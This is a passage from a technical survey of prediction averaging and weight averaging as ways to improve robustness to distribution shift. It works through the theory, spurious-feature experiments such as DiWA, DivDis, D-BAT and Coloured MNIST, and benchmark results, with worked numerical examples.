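where the sum runs over the training inputs xₛ. Take λ = 1 and K(x, x) = 1. If x is identical to a training input, the variance is 0. If it has a similarity of 0.5 to one training input and 0 to the others, the variance is 0.75. If it resembles none of them, the variance is 1. Runs that fit the same training data agree near those data and can differ freely far from them. Labels do not appear in the formula, so a change in p(y|x) alone leaves the variance as it was.

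For a given set of target inputs, the average of this variance increases with their distance from the training inputs, measured with the square of this kernel, K(x, x′)². This fits the finding that ResNet-50 networks disagreed on 16% of ImageNet images but 51% of ObjectNet images. The formula is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. Its derivation assumes that inputs don't affect each other in training, but two photographs of cows usually do, and Ramé and colleagues only sketch how to relax this assumption. The derivation also keeps the starting weights fixed, whereas the members of a deep ensemble usually start from different weights.

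Covariate shift can also increase bias, for example through support mismatch, where the new source contains inputs that never occur in training. Every run might misclassify a new kind of photograph in the same way, and nothing in the training data would correct the error.

Bias can also grow when inputs that were rare in training become common. An appendix to *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* drops the assumption that the mean prediction is nearly right on every input from the training source. The formula then includes the bias on those inputs, weighted by how often they occur in the new source. Suppose that 5% of the cow photographs in training show sand, and that the mean prediction gives "cow" a probability of 0.1 on these and is exactly right on the rest. The bias for cow photographs is then 0.05 × 0.9², or about 0.04, which is easy to overlook. In a new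 source where 90% of the cows stand on sand, it is 0.90 × 0.9², or about 0.73.

This is covariate shift when x is the whole photograph, yet all of the increase is bias, so averaging more runs would not reduce it. Ramé and colleagues' argument therefore holds for covariate shift when the training procedure gets nearly all kinds of training input right on average, including the rare ones, and the new inputs are not too far outside the training data. Otherwise, the useful question is whether different runs make different errors on the new inputs, whatever the type of shift.

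### The extra condition for averaging weights

Weight averaging has the same benefits and limits as prediction averaging only if the two give nearly the same output. Ramé and colleagues show that they do when the members' weights are close together. Let Δ be the largest distance between any member's weights and the average weights. The difference between the two outputs is of order Δ², because the first-order effects of the members' deviations sum to zero.

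For example, suppose two members are copies of the earlier toy network, which multiplies its input by one weight and then by another. One has weights 2 − d and 2 + d, and the other has the same weights in reverse order. Both members multiply the input by 4 − d², so the average of their predictions does too, while the network with averaged weights multiplies it by 4. The two methods give multipliers of 3 and 4 when d = 1, and 3.99 and 4 when d = 0.1.

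The decomposition for weight averaging is therefore the one for prediction averaging plus a fourth term of order Δ², which Ramé and colleagues call locality. Keeping this term small conflicts with reducing covariance, because members with very different predictions usually have weights that are far apart. Their method, DiWA, trains the members in separate runs to make them differ, but keeps their weights close by starting every run from the same pretrained network and keeping settings such as the learning rate within a narrow range.

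In practice, the weights do not have to be very close. It seems to be enough that the error stays low all the way along a straight line between one member's weights and another's, which is often true of networks fine-tuned from the same starting point. An experiment in the appendix to *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* tests what happens when the conditions fail. It combines 20 networks that classify pictures of everyday objects in an artistic style absent from their training data. The figures are accuracies in per cent:

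| How the networks differ | Weight averaging | Prediction averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Same starting weights, similar settings | 67.3 | 66.1 |
| Different starting weights in the final layer | 65.0 | 67.5 |
| Same starting weights, widely varying settings | 56.6 | 64.3 |

Different starting weights in the final layer helped prediction averaging, presumably by making the members more diverse, but hurt weight averaging. Widely varying settings hurt both methods, partly because some individual networks were worse, but the harm to weight averaging was far greater. A single averaged network takes much less compute to run than an ensemble, but weight averaging can use fewer kinds of diversity.

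Ramé and colleagues argue that flatness is not sufficient to explain why weight averaging helps. The older explanation they question is that averaging finds flat regions of the loss, where small changes to the weights barely change the loss. In their tests, another training method, sharpness-aware minimisation, found regions that were about as flat but gave lower OOD accuracy. Combining the two methods produced even flatter regions, but accuracy was no higher than with averaging alone and the models were less diverse. These results favour an explanation based on variance, although they come mainly from one set of images and do not rule out some benefit from flatness.

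### An error floor when models fail together

Correlated errors can limit the accuracy of any combination rule, not just averaging or voting. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, calculate this limit under simple assumptions about how errors coincide. They consider questions with two equally common answers and an unlimited number of models that all have the same accuracy, α, above 50%.

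On each question, model j has a hidden score

Zⱼ = √ρ U + √(1 − ρ) ξⱼ

U and ξⱼ are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. U is the same for every model and represents how easy the question is, while ξⱼ is specific to model j. A model answers wrongly when its score falls below the threshold that gives it accuracy α. The parameter ρ is the correlation between any two models' hidden scores.

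Once U is fixed, the models' errors are independent. With an unlimited number of models, the majority is therefore right on every question where each model has a better than even chance of being right, and wrong on every question where each has a worse than even chance. No other rule does better, because the models are interchangeable and the two answers are symmetric. The error rate of the best possible rule approaches

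Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α)/√ρ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. If ρ is 0, the error rate falls to zero. If ρ is 1, it stays at 1 − α and the ensemble is no better than one model.

Suppose each model is right 80% of the time and ρ is 0.55, the average that Turkmen and colleagues estimated for 12 language models on medical questions. A majority vote of five such models would be wrong about 15% of the time, and a vote of an unlimited number would be wrong 12.8% of the time. If their errors were independent, a vote of five would be wrong only 5.8% of the time.

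The correlation between two models' errors is lower than the ρ in this formula, at about 0.33 with these values. When one model is wrong, a second is wrong about 47% of the time, compared with 20% if their errors were independent. Even a moderate correlation between errors therefore removes most of the benefit of a large ensemble.

Turkmen and colleagues' statistical model closely reproduced how often a given number of the 12 models were wrong on the same medical question, although it was not directly fitted to match this. But the formula for the floor also requires all models to be equally accurate and all pairs to be equally correlated, which real models are not. It also assumes that the rule uses only the models' answers. A rule that could use their confidence, or other information about which questions are hard, might do better.

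When correlations differ between pairs of models, the choice of members matters. Turkmen and colleagues prove that if errors were independent, the best ensemble of a given size would consist of the most accurate models. When errors are correlated, adding a somewhat weaker model can help more than adding a stronger one that repeats the existing members' mistakes. For models with 80% accuracy, reducing ρ from 0.55 to 0.2 would lower the error floor from 12.8% to 3.0%.

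## Experiments with misleading features planted in the data

Nobody has a complete list of the spurious features in a collection of natural photographs. Researchers therefore build datasets to which they add known spurious features, such as coloured patches or backgrounds, and change only how those features relate to the label. They can then check which features a network uses and when averaging several networks helps.

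### How two wrong predictions can average to a right one

Lin and colleagues describe a task with three classes: dogs, cows and camels. In the training photographs, dogs are black and stand on a floor, cows are dotted and stand on grass, and camels are brown and stand on sand. One model learns the animal's shape and the background, and another learns the shape and the fur. Both then classify a brown dog on grass. The first model's scores for dog, cow and camel are (0.4, 0.6, 0), because grass suggests a cow. The second model's scores are (0.4, 0, 0.6), because brown fur suggests a camel. Both models are wrong, but the mean of their scores is (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), which correctly ranks dog first.

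Averaging leaves the score from the shape at 0.4 and halves the score from each spurious feature. This works only because the spurious features point to different wrong classes. If brown fur also suggested a cow, the mean would be (0.4, 0.6, 0) and the ensemble would be wrong too. With two classes this always happens, because there is only one wrong class.

The models must also be about equally confident. If we multiply the second model's scores by three, they become (1.2, 0, 1.8), the mean becomes (0.8, 0.3, 0.9), and "camel" wins. Any factor above two has the same effect. Lin and colleagues found this imbalance in practice when they averaged a pretrained network with an overconfident fine-tuned version of it.

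### Counting the cases

Lin and colleagues also work out how much combining two models helps on average. In their example, each model effectively adds up five votes. Two come from invariant features and always go to the correct class. The other three come from spurious features, which always agree with the label in training. In the new data, each spurious feature keeps its link to the label with probability 1 − p and otherwise points to one of the three classes at random, so it points to each wrong class with probability p/3. A larger p means a larger shift.

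A single model is wrong if all three spurious features point to the same wrong class, which then wins by three votes to two. This has probability 2(p/3)³, since there are two wrong classes. If two spurious features point to one wrong class and the third points to the other, the correct class ties with the first, two votes each. That can happen in six ways, so it has probability 6(p/3)³. Splitting ties evenly gives

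single-model error = 2(p/3)³ + ½ × 6(p/3)³ = 5p³/27

The second model uses two other invariant features and three other spurious ones, so the ensemble has four invariant votes and six spurious votes. It can fail in four ways:

| Where the six spurious votes go | Correct class against its rival | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| All six to one wrong class | 4–6, wrong | 2(p/3)⁶ |
| Five to one wrong class, one to the other | 4–5, wrong | 12(p/3)⁶ |
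| Five to one wrong class, one to the correct class | 5–5, tie | 12(p/3)⁵(1 − 2p/3) |
| Four to one wrong class, two to the other | 4–4, tie | 30(p/3)⁶ |

Counting half of each tie as an error gives

ensemble error = 2p⁵/81 + 17p⁶/729

At p = 0.9, the single model is right 86.5% of the time and the ensemble 97.3%. The paper's main text gives the single-model error as p³/9, which would make the accuracy 91.9%, but that formula includes only the errors from ties. The proof in appendix F.1 gives 5p³/27, which yields the 86.5% above and is right, since the paper's simulation gives an accuracy of 86.6%.

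By the same count, when all three spurious features mislead each model, the ensemble is still correct half the time. In half of these cases, both models predict the same wrong class, which beats the correct class by six votes to four. In the other half, they predict different wrong classes, and the correct class wins with four votes against three for each of those classes.

Overlap between the models reduces the gain. If they share one invariant and one spurious feature, the ensemble's accuracy at p = 0.9 falls from 97.3% to 94.6%. Averaging the weights instead of the predictions gives 94.8%. In this simplified model, prediction averaging counts a shared feature twice and weight averaging counts it four times. The extra counting helps if the shared features are mostly invariant. Lin and colleagues offer this to explain why weight averaging sometimes does better on shifted data, though the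 difference here is only 0.2 points. In another of their examples, adding a model that had learned no invariant features made the ensemble worse than the better model alone.

Lin and colleagues describe the improvement as reducing the harm done by bias, because models trained on unlimited data would still make these errors. But if the random seed determines which features a model learns, the errors that averaging removes come from variance between training runs.

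The result depends most on the assumption that the spurious features fail independently. If a new source made all six point to the same wrong class, each model would choose that class by three votes to two, and the ensemble would choose it by six to four. The 97.3% is an average over random shifts, most of which are much milder than this case.

### Thirty-two colour patches and one

To test the theory on trained networks, Lin and colleagues surrounded images of handwritten digits with 32 colour patches. In training, each patch had a fixed colour for each of the ten digit classes. In the test images, each patch independently took a random colour with probability p. The networks were small, with 64 hidden units, and members of an ensemble differed only in their starting weights.

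At p = 0.70, two networks were right on 71.1% and 71.8% of the test images, and the average of their predictions was right on 78.6%. At p = 0.90, they scored 26.0% and 26.6%, and the average scored 29.3%. A second experiment averaged up to 16 networks and compared the 32 patches with a version in which all the patches had the same colour, so that there was only one spurious feature. The figures are accuracies in per cent:

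| Networks averaged | 32 features, p = 0.70 | 32 features, p = 0.80 | 32 features, p = 0.90 | One feature, p = 0.70 | One feature, p = 0.80 | One feature, p = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.7 | 49.3 | 26.7 | 37.4 | 27.9 | 19.3 |
| 2 | 78.9 | 56.0 | 29.9 | 37.3 | 27.8 | 19.2 |
| 16 | 86.8 | 64.9 | 34.5 | 37.4 | 27.8 | 19.2 |

Averaging 16 networks did not improve accuracy when the data had one spurious feature, the colour. A rule that looks only at the colour is right whenever the colour has kept its link to the label, and one time in ten when the colour is random. If the colour is random with probability p, the rule's accuracy is 1 − 0.9p, which is 37%, 28% and 19% for p = 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. The networks scored almost exactly the same, so they must all have been following the colour and ignoring the digit.

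With 32 features, different networks relied on different patches. Lin and colleagues confirmed this by blacking out one patch at a time and measuring how much each network's prediction changed. The ensemble used more patches than either member.

The ensemble may have gained accuracy without relying more on the digit. At p = 0.70, each patch still indicates the correct class 37% of the time and any particular wrong class only 7% of the time. A rule that ignored the digit and picked the class with the most matching patches would be right on more than 95% of the images, well above the 86.8% that 16 networks reached. Averaging can therefore raise accuracy substantially just by combining more of the spurious evidence, which helps when that evidence has become weaker but still favors the correct class on average.

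### A single feature that reverses

Coloured MNIST, in which colour agrees with the label in most training images and disagrees in most test images, is a much harsher case. It has one spurious feature and two classes, so the mechanism that Lin and colleagues describe cannot operate. The developers of DiWA, the method that averages the weights of separately fine-tuned networks, predicted that it would fail here and tested the prediction. These are accuracies, in per cent, in the setting with reversed colours:

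| Method | Settings chosen with training-source data | Settings chosen with labelled test-source data |
|---|---|---|
| One network, ordinary training | 10.3 | 21.5 |
| Prediction averaging, 20 networks | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| DiWA, 20 networks | 10.6 | 10.6 |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 10.2 | 58.5 |

A classifier that always follows the colour scores 10%, so both kinds of average had learned the colour rule. Increasing DiWA to 60 networks gave 10.3%. Labelled test data made no difference to the averages, because they included every network, but it did help pick a somewhat better single network.

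Invariant risk minimisation, Arjovsky and colleagues' method, did far better than averaging when the experimenters chose its settings using labelled test data. Without those labels, it did no better than ordinary training. Changing the training objective could produce a better classifier, but the experimenters could not identify it using ordinary validation data.

### Digits over photographs

The patch experiments compare many spurious features with one. Hidayat's bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *When Do Deep Ensembles Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2026), instead varies how hard a single spurious feature is to learn. Hidayat placed black silhouettes of handwritten digits over small photographs. Each of the ten digits had its own set of N background photographs, with no overlap between sets, so a network could get every training label right by memorising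 the 10N backgrounds. Memorising them gets harder as N grows.

The main test used the same backgrounds but shuffled which set went with which digit. A second test used new photographs as backgrounds. Hidayat trained ensembles of up to eight small convolutional networks with about 62,000 parameters each, and repeated every setting 20 times, with five versions of the dataset and four training runs on each. Most of the networks minimised squared error, and some minimised cross-entropy. The accuracies below are in per cent, and the cross-entropy row follows from the differences that the thesis reports:

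| Backgrounds per digit | Test | Training loss | One network | Eight networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | shuffled | squared error | 37.5 | 42.1 |
| 8 | shuffled | squared error | 71.3 | 88.4 |
| 8 | shuffled | cross-entropy | 38.2 | 37.3 |
| 4 | new photographs | squared error | 45.7 | 67.6 |

With eight backgrounds per digit, averaging raised accuracy by 17.1 points (95% confidence interval 8.4 to 26.8). Most of that gain came from adding the second network. With only one or two backgrounds, nearly every prediction followed the background, and averaging did not help. With 32 or more, a single network was already over 91% accurate, so there was little left to gain.

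Hidayat suggests that averaging helps when networks can learn the shortcut but do not learn it the same way in every run. In support of this, with eight backgrounds, the share of predictions that matched the background's original digit fell from 26.9% for one network to 16.3% for an ensemble of eight. Some of these predictions were correct, since the ensemble was wrong on only 11.6% of the images, so the shuffle must have left some digits with their own backgrounds. The measure covers only the final prediction, so it does not show how much each network in the ensemble relied on the background.

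The difference between the two tests with four backgrounds also fits Lin and colleagues' account. Networks that have memorised a background all associate it with the same digit, so they tend to make the same error after the shuffle. A new photograph has no such association, so the networks' errors on it are probably more scattered and cancel more easily. According to the thesis, the two tests aren't directly comparable, because new photographs change the inputs as well as removing the shortcut.

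Averaging helped much less under cross-entropy loss, the usual choice for classifiers, so the large gain depends on a less common way of training them. The largest gain under cross-entropy was 5.3 points (confidence interval 0.3 to 9.9), with 16 backgrounds per digit. With eight backgrounds, the ensemble was about as accurate as one network.

Larger networks kept relying on the shortcut as the number of backgrounds grew, presumably because they had enough capacity to memorise more of them. With eight backgrounds, two types of Wide ResNet, with about 175,000 and 369,000 parameters, scored 13.0% and 26.6% on the shuffled test, far below the small network's 71.3%. But with 16 backgrounds, one network of the larger type beat an ensemble of two networks of the smaller type by 25.4 percentage points, although the total number of parameters was nearly the same.

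That comparison is less certain than the main result. Its confidence interval runs from 7.4 to 42.5 points, and Hidayat excluded Wide ResNet runs that scored below 90% on ordinary test images. At 16 backgrounds, this removed six of 20 results for the smaller Wide ResNet and one of ten for the larger. The thesis still shows that a two-member ensemble does not always use parameters better than one larger network.

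### Training models to disagree

If every ordinary training run learns the same easy feature, more runs will not produce a model that uses another one. Teney and colleagues demonstrated this with collages of four small pictures: a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a vehicle. In training, all four pictures agreed with the label. In each of four tests, only one picture did. Networks trained in the ordinary way scored 99.8% when that picture was the handwritten digit and about 50%, the same as guessing, when it was the house number or the vehicle. Averaging ordinary networks "completely failed" to solve the problem.

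The networks could learn the other pictures when training forced them to differ from one another. Teney and colleagues added a penalty that made different models sensitive to different changes in the input, and restricted those changes to ones that occur in natural images. With eight models and further fine-tuning, the best model for each test averaged 84.8% accuracy across the four tests, compared with 85.5% from training directly on data from each test.

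Another approach uses unlabelled inputs from the new source. In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) propose DivDis, which trains one network with several output layers, or heads. Every head must predict the training labels correctly, but the heads' predictions on the new inputs must be as close as possible to statistically independent. DivDis measures dependence with mutual information, which is zero if knowing one head's prediction doesn't help you guess another's.

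Suppose the training photographs show cows on grass and camels on sand, and the new ones show both animals equally often on both backgrounds. A head that classifies by animal and a head that classifies by background agree on half of the new photographs, and the mutual information between their predictions is zero. Maximising disagreement alone could instead produce a head that always gives the opposite of the background head's answer. That head would still depend on the background, and the mutual information would be at its maximum. A further penalty stops a head from assigning nearly all the new inputs to one class.

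D-BAT, which Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, proposed at about the same time, trains separate networks one after another. The first learns in the ordinary way. The second must also fit the training labels, but pays a penalty for agreeing with the first on unlabelled new inputs. For two classes, the penalty on each input is

−log(a(1 − b) + (1 − a)b)

where a and b are the probabilities that the two models give to the first class. If a is 0.9, the penalty is 1.71 when b is also 0.9 and 0.20 when b is 0.1. The second network therefore has a reason to look for a feature that the first one did not use. Pagliardini and colleagues tried training both networks at once, but found it unstable.

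Both methods can find features that ordinary training misses. Lee and colleagues report that DivDis raised accuracy on the hardest group of Waterbirds images by more than 15% when they tuned it without background labels. In tasks where the spurious feature predicted every training label, DivDis with four labels from the new source did better than two fine-tuning methods that used 128. Pagliardini and colleagues report that D-BAT reduced shortcut learning and improved uncertainty estimates on several datasets. Both methods have an advantage over an ordinary ensemble because they use inputs from the new source during training.

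Neither method fixes structural failure. Lee and colleagues note that the heads will not differ if only one function has a low training loss. In Coloured MNIST, a head that switched from colour to shape would fit the training labels worse. D-BAT's derivation also assumes that some classifier is optimal on both the training source and the new one.

The second model can also disagree with the first on the new inputs without learning anything about the animal. If those inputs came from a different camera, the second model could rely on the same background as the first but reverse its answer whenever it detected that camera. It would then fit the training data and keep D-BAT's penalty low.

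### Choosing among models that disagree

Averaging models that were trained to disagree does not show which one is right. Suppose one head classifies by the animal and the other by the background, and both are confident. For a cow on sand, the first gives "cow" a probability of 0.95 and the second gives it 0.05, so the average is 0.50. Pagliardini and colleagues regard this as useful, because users can see from such an average that the training data do not determine the answer. But someone who needs a correct label has to find out which head to trust, and they cannot do that with validation data from the training source.

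In DivDis, a person labels the new inputs on which the heads disagree most. With two heads and two classes, exactly one head is right on each of these inputs. If the better head is right on 90% of them, one label will identify it 90% of the time, and the majority of five independent labels will identify it 99% of the time. Lee and colleagues used 16 labels by default and sometimes needed only one. Only the chosen head makes the final predictions, so this is model selection rather than ensembling.

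A person can also inspect maps of the image regions that influence each head, which requires no labels from the new source. This should work for cows and camels, where the animal and the background occupy different regions. It would be less reliable for the chest X-rays that Zech and colleagues studied. Most regions of those images were each enough to identify the hospital, so a map that highlighted the lungs would not prove that a network was using signs of disease.

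On real tissue slides, accuracy depended heavily on which classifier was chosen. Teney and colleagues used Camelyon17, a benchmark of slides from several hospitals. They kept the feature-extracting part of a network fixed and retrained only its final classifier. With ordinary training, the classifier scored 68.4% at the test hospital. The best of 12 classifiers trained to differ from one another scored 81.6%, but they picked it using the test results. The models that did best at a separate validation hospital were usually not the ones that did best at the test hospital, so labels from one new hospital may not identify the right model for another.

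A small number of labeled images from the test hospital may be enough to tell which models are more accurate there. In a few repeated experiments, Teney and colleagues set aside 1% of that hospital's images, fewer than 1,000. The models' accuracy on this sample had a correlation of 0.9987 with their accuracy on the test hospital's images.

### From planted features to natural images

Experiments with planted features can establish causes. If accuracy changes when a researcher shuffles only the backgrounds, the backgrounds caused the change. Hidayat also trained the small network on digits without backgrounds, and it scored about 94%, so the failures were not due to illegible digits. Planted features can also refute general claims. Coloured MNIST, for example, is a counterexample to the claim that averaging enough networks removes dependence on spurious features.

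These experiments cannot show how common each case is in natural data. In the patch, collage and Delft datasets, the spurious features predicted every training label, whereas natural ones are usually less reliable. Most of the networks were also very small. More importantly, the experimenters chose the number of spurious features and whether they would fail independently. At a new hospital, many features may change together, and averaging then helps less than it does when 32 patches change at random.

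Lin and colleagues looked for their mechanism in natural images using CLIP, a network pretrained on images and their captions. They averaged its weights with those of a version fine-tuned on ImageNet, then tested all three networks on ImageNet and five shifted versions of it. On the shifted datasets, the averaged network was right on a substantial share of the images that both original networks got wrong. Both original networks were right and the averaged one wrong on only about 0.5% of images in each dataset.

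On two of the shifted datasets, these corrections exceeded the total accuracy gain over the better original network. Averaging lost some of the benefit on images that only one network had classified correctly, because the overconfident fine-tuned network often determined the combined prediction even when it was wrong.

Some of the corrections may be accidents rather than evidence that different spurious features cancelled, because averaging weights can change a prediction in ways that averaging outputs cannot. Lin and colleagues allow for this by subtracting the cases where averaging made a correct prediction wrong. That adjustment may be too small, since images that both networks get wrong are probably closer to the boundary between classes, where small changes are more likely to alter the prediction. But maps of influential image regions also suggest that the two networks relied on different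 features, as the theory requires.

The two networks had also learned from very different data, which is more likely than a change of random seed to give them different features.

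## Benchmark tests of averaged predictions and averaged weights

On natural-image benchmarks, averaging the predictions of several networks usually raises accuracy on shifted data by a few percentage points. Averaging their weights does about as well if all the networks started from the same pretrained network. Either gain is often much smaller than the drop in accuracy that the shift causes.

### Deep ensembles on corrupted images

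Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, gave the standard recipe for a deep ensemble:

1. Create several networks, five by default, with the same architecture and different random starting weights.
2. Train each one separately on the whole training set, in its own random order, with a loss such as cross-entropy that is lowest when the probabilities are right.
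3. Average the networks' probabilities with equal weight.

Older ensembles of decision trees often use bagging, which trains each member on a random sample of the training set, drawn with replacement. If the training set is large, each sample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bagging made their ensembles of deep networks worse. Random starting weights and shuffling already made the networks differ enough, and deep networks usually benefit from more data.

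In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Nado and colleagues compared ensembles of ten networks with other ways of estimating uncertainty. They trained the models on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and tested them on images with 16 kinds of distortion, each at five intensities. Every method became less accurate as the distortion grew, but the ensembles stayed the most accurate. On CIFAR-10, ensembles kept improving as networks were added, up to 50, but five networks gave most of the gain. This fits the variance formula, by which five networks achieve 80% of the possible reduction in variance.

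They also measured expected calibration error, which groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across groups. Temperature scaling, a common way to reduce this error, divides a network's class scores by a constant, the temperature, before converting them to probabilities. A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme. Temperatures chosen on ordinary validation data worked well on ordinary test images, but calibration error rose sharply as distortion increased. Ensembles had lower calibration error under strong distortion.

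Ensembles did not perform best on every test. On rotated and displaced handwritten digits, all the methods had similar accuracy. Stochastic variational inference, which learns a probability distribution for each weight, had the best Brier scores under strong shift.

Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026), in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, ran a similar comparison on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 networks. They used four members and repeated everything with five seeds. Monte Carlo dropout, one of the alternatives, runs a single network several times, switches off random units each time, and averages the results. In this table, "corrupted" means distortion at the highest intensity, and all figures are percentages:

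| Method | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, corrupted | Calibration error, ordinary | Calibration error, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 94.1 | 55.8 | 3.4 | 32.3 |
| Deep ensemble | 95.2 | 57.5 | 0.7 | 20.6 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 93.6 | 57.8 | 2.1 | 25.1 |
| BatchEnsemble | 93.8 | 54.7 | 3.2 | 30.8 |

The single network's accuracy was 38.3 points lower on corrupted images than on ordinary ones, and the deep ensemble recovered only 1.7 of those points. The ensemble made about 19% fewer errors than the single network on ordinary images but only 4% fewer on corrupted ones. Monte Carlo dropout scored slightly higher than the deep ensemble on corrupted images, although the paper's text says deep ensembles had the best accuracy on every benchmark. The confidence intervals overlap, so this difference may be due to chance.

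The ensemble improved the probabilities far more than the accuracy. Its cross-entropy loss on corrupted images was 1.682, against 2.545 for one network, so the probability it gave to the correct class was about 2.4 times as high, taking the geometric mean over images. When members agree on a wrong class with different degrees of confidence, averaging leaves the answer wrong but makes it less certain. The ensemble was still badly overconfident. Its average confidence was about 78%, if its confidence was too high at every level, while only 57.5% of its answers were right.

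### Ensembles whose members hardly differ

BatchEnsemble, the last method in the table, is designed to give the benefit of an ensemble without storing several networks. All members share one weight matrix W in each layer. Member i multiplies each entry of W by one number for its row and one for its column, which gives the matrix W ∘ (rᵢsᵢᵀ). A layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs has 262,144 weights. Four separate networks would need 1,048,576 for this layer, while BatchEnsemble with four members needs 266,240.

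Zamyatin and colleagues found that BatchEnsemble behaved much like a single network. They measured disagreement as the entropy (a measure of uncertainty) of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the members' predictions. On corrupted images, disagreement was 0.176 for the deep ensemble and 0.008 for BatchEnsemble. In a separate test on handwritten digits, BatchEnsemble's members almost always gave the same answer and had nearly identical weights. The original BatchEnsemble paper had reported better results with larger networks and longer training, so this finding may not extend to those settings.

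Separately trained networks do not always disagree. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy, 2026) tested ensembles of five graph neural networks, which work on data such as molecules and road maps. Each node of the graph repeatedly combines its own information with that of its neighbours. On three classification tasks, averaging the five networks' predictions raised accuracy from 71.0% to 71.1%, from 85.4% to 85.6% and from 97.0% to 97.2%. It raised the probability of the correct label by less than 1%, compared with roughly 20% in earlier work on images.

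They also tested two of the datasets under covariate shift, training on nodes with loosely connected neighbourhoods and testing on nodes with tightly connected ones. Performance fell substantially, but the ensembles still raised the probability of the correct answer by less than 1% on the classification task and less than 3% on the regression task.

The networks had different weights but nearly the same predictions. Vieira and colleagues attribute this to smoothing, in which combining information from neighbours makes the predictions for neighbouring nodes similar, and to training, which fixes the predictions at the labelled nodes. They prove that these two constraints together limit how much the networks' predictions can differ.

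Suppose three nodes form a chain, A–B–C, and every network predicts 0 at A and 1 at C, as the labels require. If a network predicts 0.5 + d at B, the squared differences along the two links add up to 0.5 + 2d². If smoothing keeps the average of this sum across networks at or below 0.6, the average of d² is at most 0.05, and so is the variance of the predictions at B. With a limit of 0.52, the variance is at most 0.01. But the true label at B may be 0 or 1, and then all the networks have a similar error, which averaging barely reduces.

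The theorem assumes a given amount of smoothing, so it does not prove that trained networks must be this smooth. It covers only predictions about nodes, although the ensembles also disagreed little about whole molecules.

### Matching confidence before averaging

Another way to get diversity is to combine models trained by different methods. In *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift*, Kumar, Ma and colleagues (2022) combined a standard model with a "robust" one, whose training discourages the use of spurious features. The robust model usually has higher OOD accuracy and lower ID accuracy than the standard one. They first chose a temperature for each model so that its average confidence on ID validation data equaled its accuracy there, then averaged the two models' probabilities.

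The first step matters because the two kinds of training can produce different degrees of overconfidence. Suppose there are two classes and the robust model gives the correct one a probability of 0.80. The standard model's score for the wrong class is 3 higher than its score for the correct class, so it gives the correct class a probability of only 0.05. The average is 0.42, and the ensemble is wrong. If the right temperature for the standard model is 3, dividing its scores by 3 reduces the difference to 1 and raises its probability for the correct class to 0.27. The average is then 0.53, and the ensemble is right.

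Kumar and colleagues tested the method on eleven natural shifts, such as satellite data from a new continent, new species of a familiar animal, and photographs in place of sketches. They also tested three shifts in which a spurious feature was anticorrelated with the label, meaning that it pointed to the wrong class in the new data. One of these was Waterbirds, with its backgrounds reversed. Accuracies are in per cent, and those for the anticorrelated shifts are for the worst group:

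| Model | ID, natural shifts | OOD, natural shifts | OOD, anticorrelated shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 88.7 | 65.2 | 60.9 |
| Robust | 86.8 | 72.3 | 83.2 |
| Calibrated ensemble | 90.3 | 74.5 | about 75 |

The last figure follows from the paper's averages for the 11 natural shifts and for all 14 shifts. The ensemble matched or beat both of its members on 10 of the 11 natural shifts, but its accuracy fell between theirs on all three anticorrelated shifts.

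The paper's theory predicts this pattern. It assumes that the two models' outputs are independent within each class. If the spurious feature is missing from the new data, the standard model's output doesn't favor any class, so the robust model determines the prediction. If the signals that both models use weaken equally, combining the models still helps. But if the spurious feature points to the wrong class, the standard model's output favors that class, and the ensemble does worse than the robust model alone.

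Over all 14 shifts, calibration raised the ensemble's OOD accuracy from 73.1% to 74.7%. The robust model alone scored 74.6%, so the ensemble's main advantage over it was higher ID accuracy, at 90.0% compared with 86.9%. Combining two standard models or two robust ones did worse than combining one of each.

Calibrating on ID data does not make the models well calibrated on OOD data. After calibration, the standard model's calibration error was 1.6% on ID data and 11.3% on OOD data, and the robust model's was 2.3% and 6.8%. The method can still work because the combined prediction depends on the models' relative confidence, so if both are overconfident to the same degree, neither has too much influence. But the standard model was sometimes more confident than the robust one on OOD data despite being less accurate, and calibrating on ID data cannot correct that.

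### Unequal weights for different members

An ensemble can also give some members more weight than others. When Kumar and colleagues chose the weights that maximised ID accuracy, without calibration, OOD accuracy averaged 72.1% over the 14 shifts, lower than with equal weights. This method can give a large weight to a model that relies on a spurious feature, because the feature predicts the label on ID data.

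Cetinkaya, Agirman and Tekin (2026), in *Robust Satisficing Ensemble*, choose weights that limit how quickly performance worsens as the data change. Their method starts from a target loss τ, slightly above what the ensemble achieves on reference data. It then looks for the weights with the lowest fragility, which is the smallest κ such that

loss on q ≤ τ + κ D(q, q₀)

for every possible mix of classes q. Here q₀ is the mix in the reference data and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far q is from q₀. The theory assumes label shift, so the loss within each class stays the same.

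Suppose there are two equally common classes and the target τ is 0.50. One choice of weights gives losses of 0.20 and 0.60 on the two classes, or 0.40 on average. Another gives 0.40 and 0.45, or 0.425 on average. The first choice is better on the reference data, but its fragility is about 0.16 because its loss exceeds the target when the second class becomes common enough. The second choice keeps the loss below 0.50 for any mix of classes, so its fragility is zero and the method selects it.

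Cetinkaya and colleagues applied this to eight existing language models from several developers. In the most severe test, every example belonged to the class that the models found hardest on average. These are the accuracies, in per cent:

| Way of combining the eight models | Film reviews, five ratings | Questions, six types |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 25.1 | 61.7 |
| Majority vote | 25.3 | 60.8 |
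| Weights with the lowest average loss | 28.3 | 67.1 |
| Weights chosen for the worst case | 32.5 | 69.9 |
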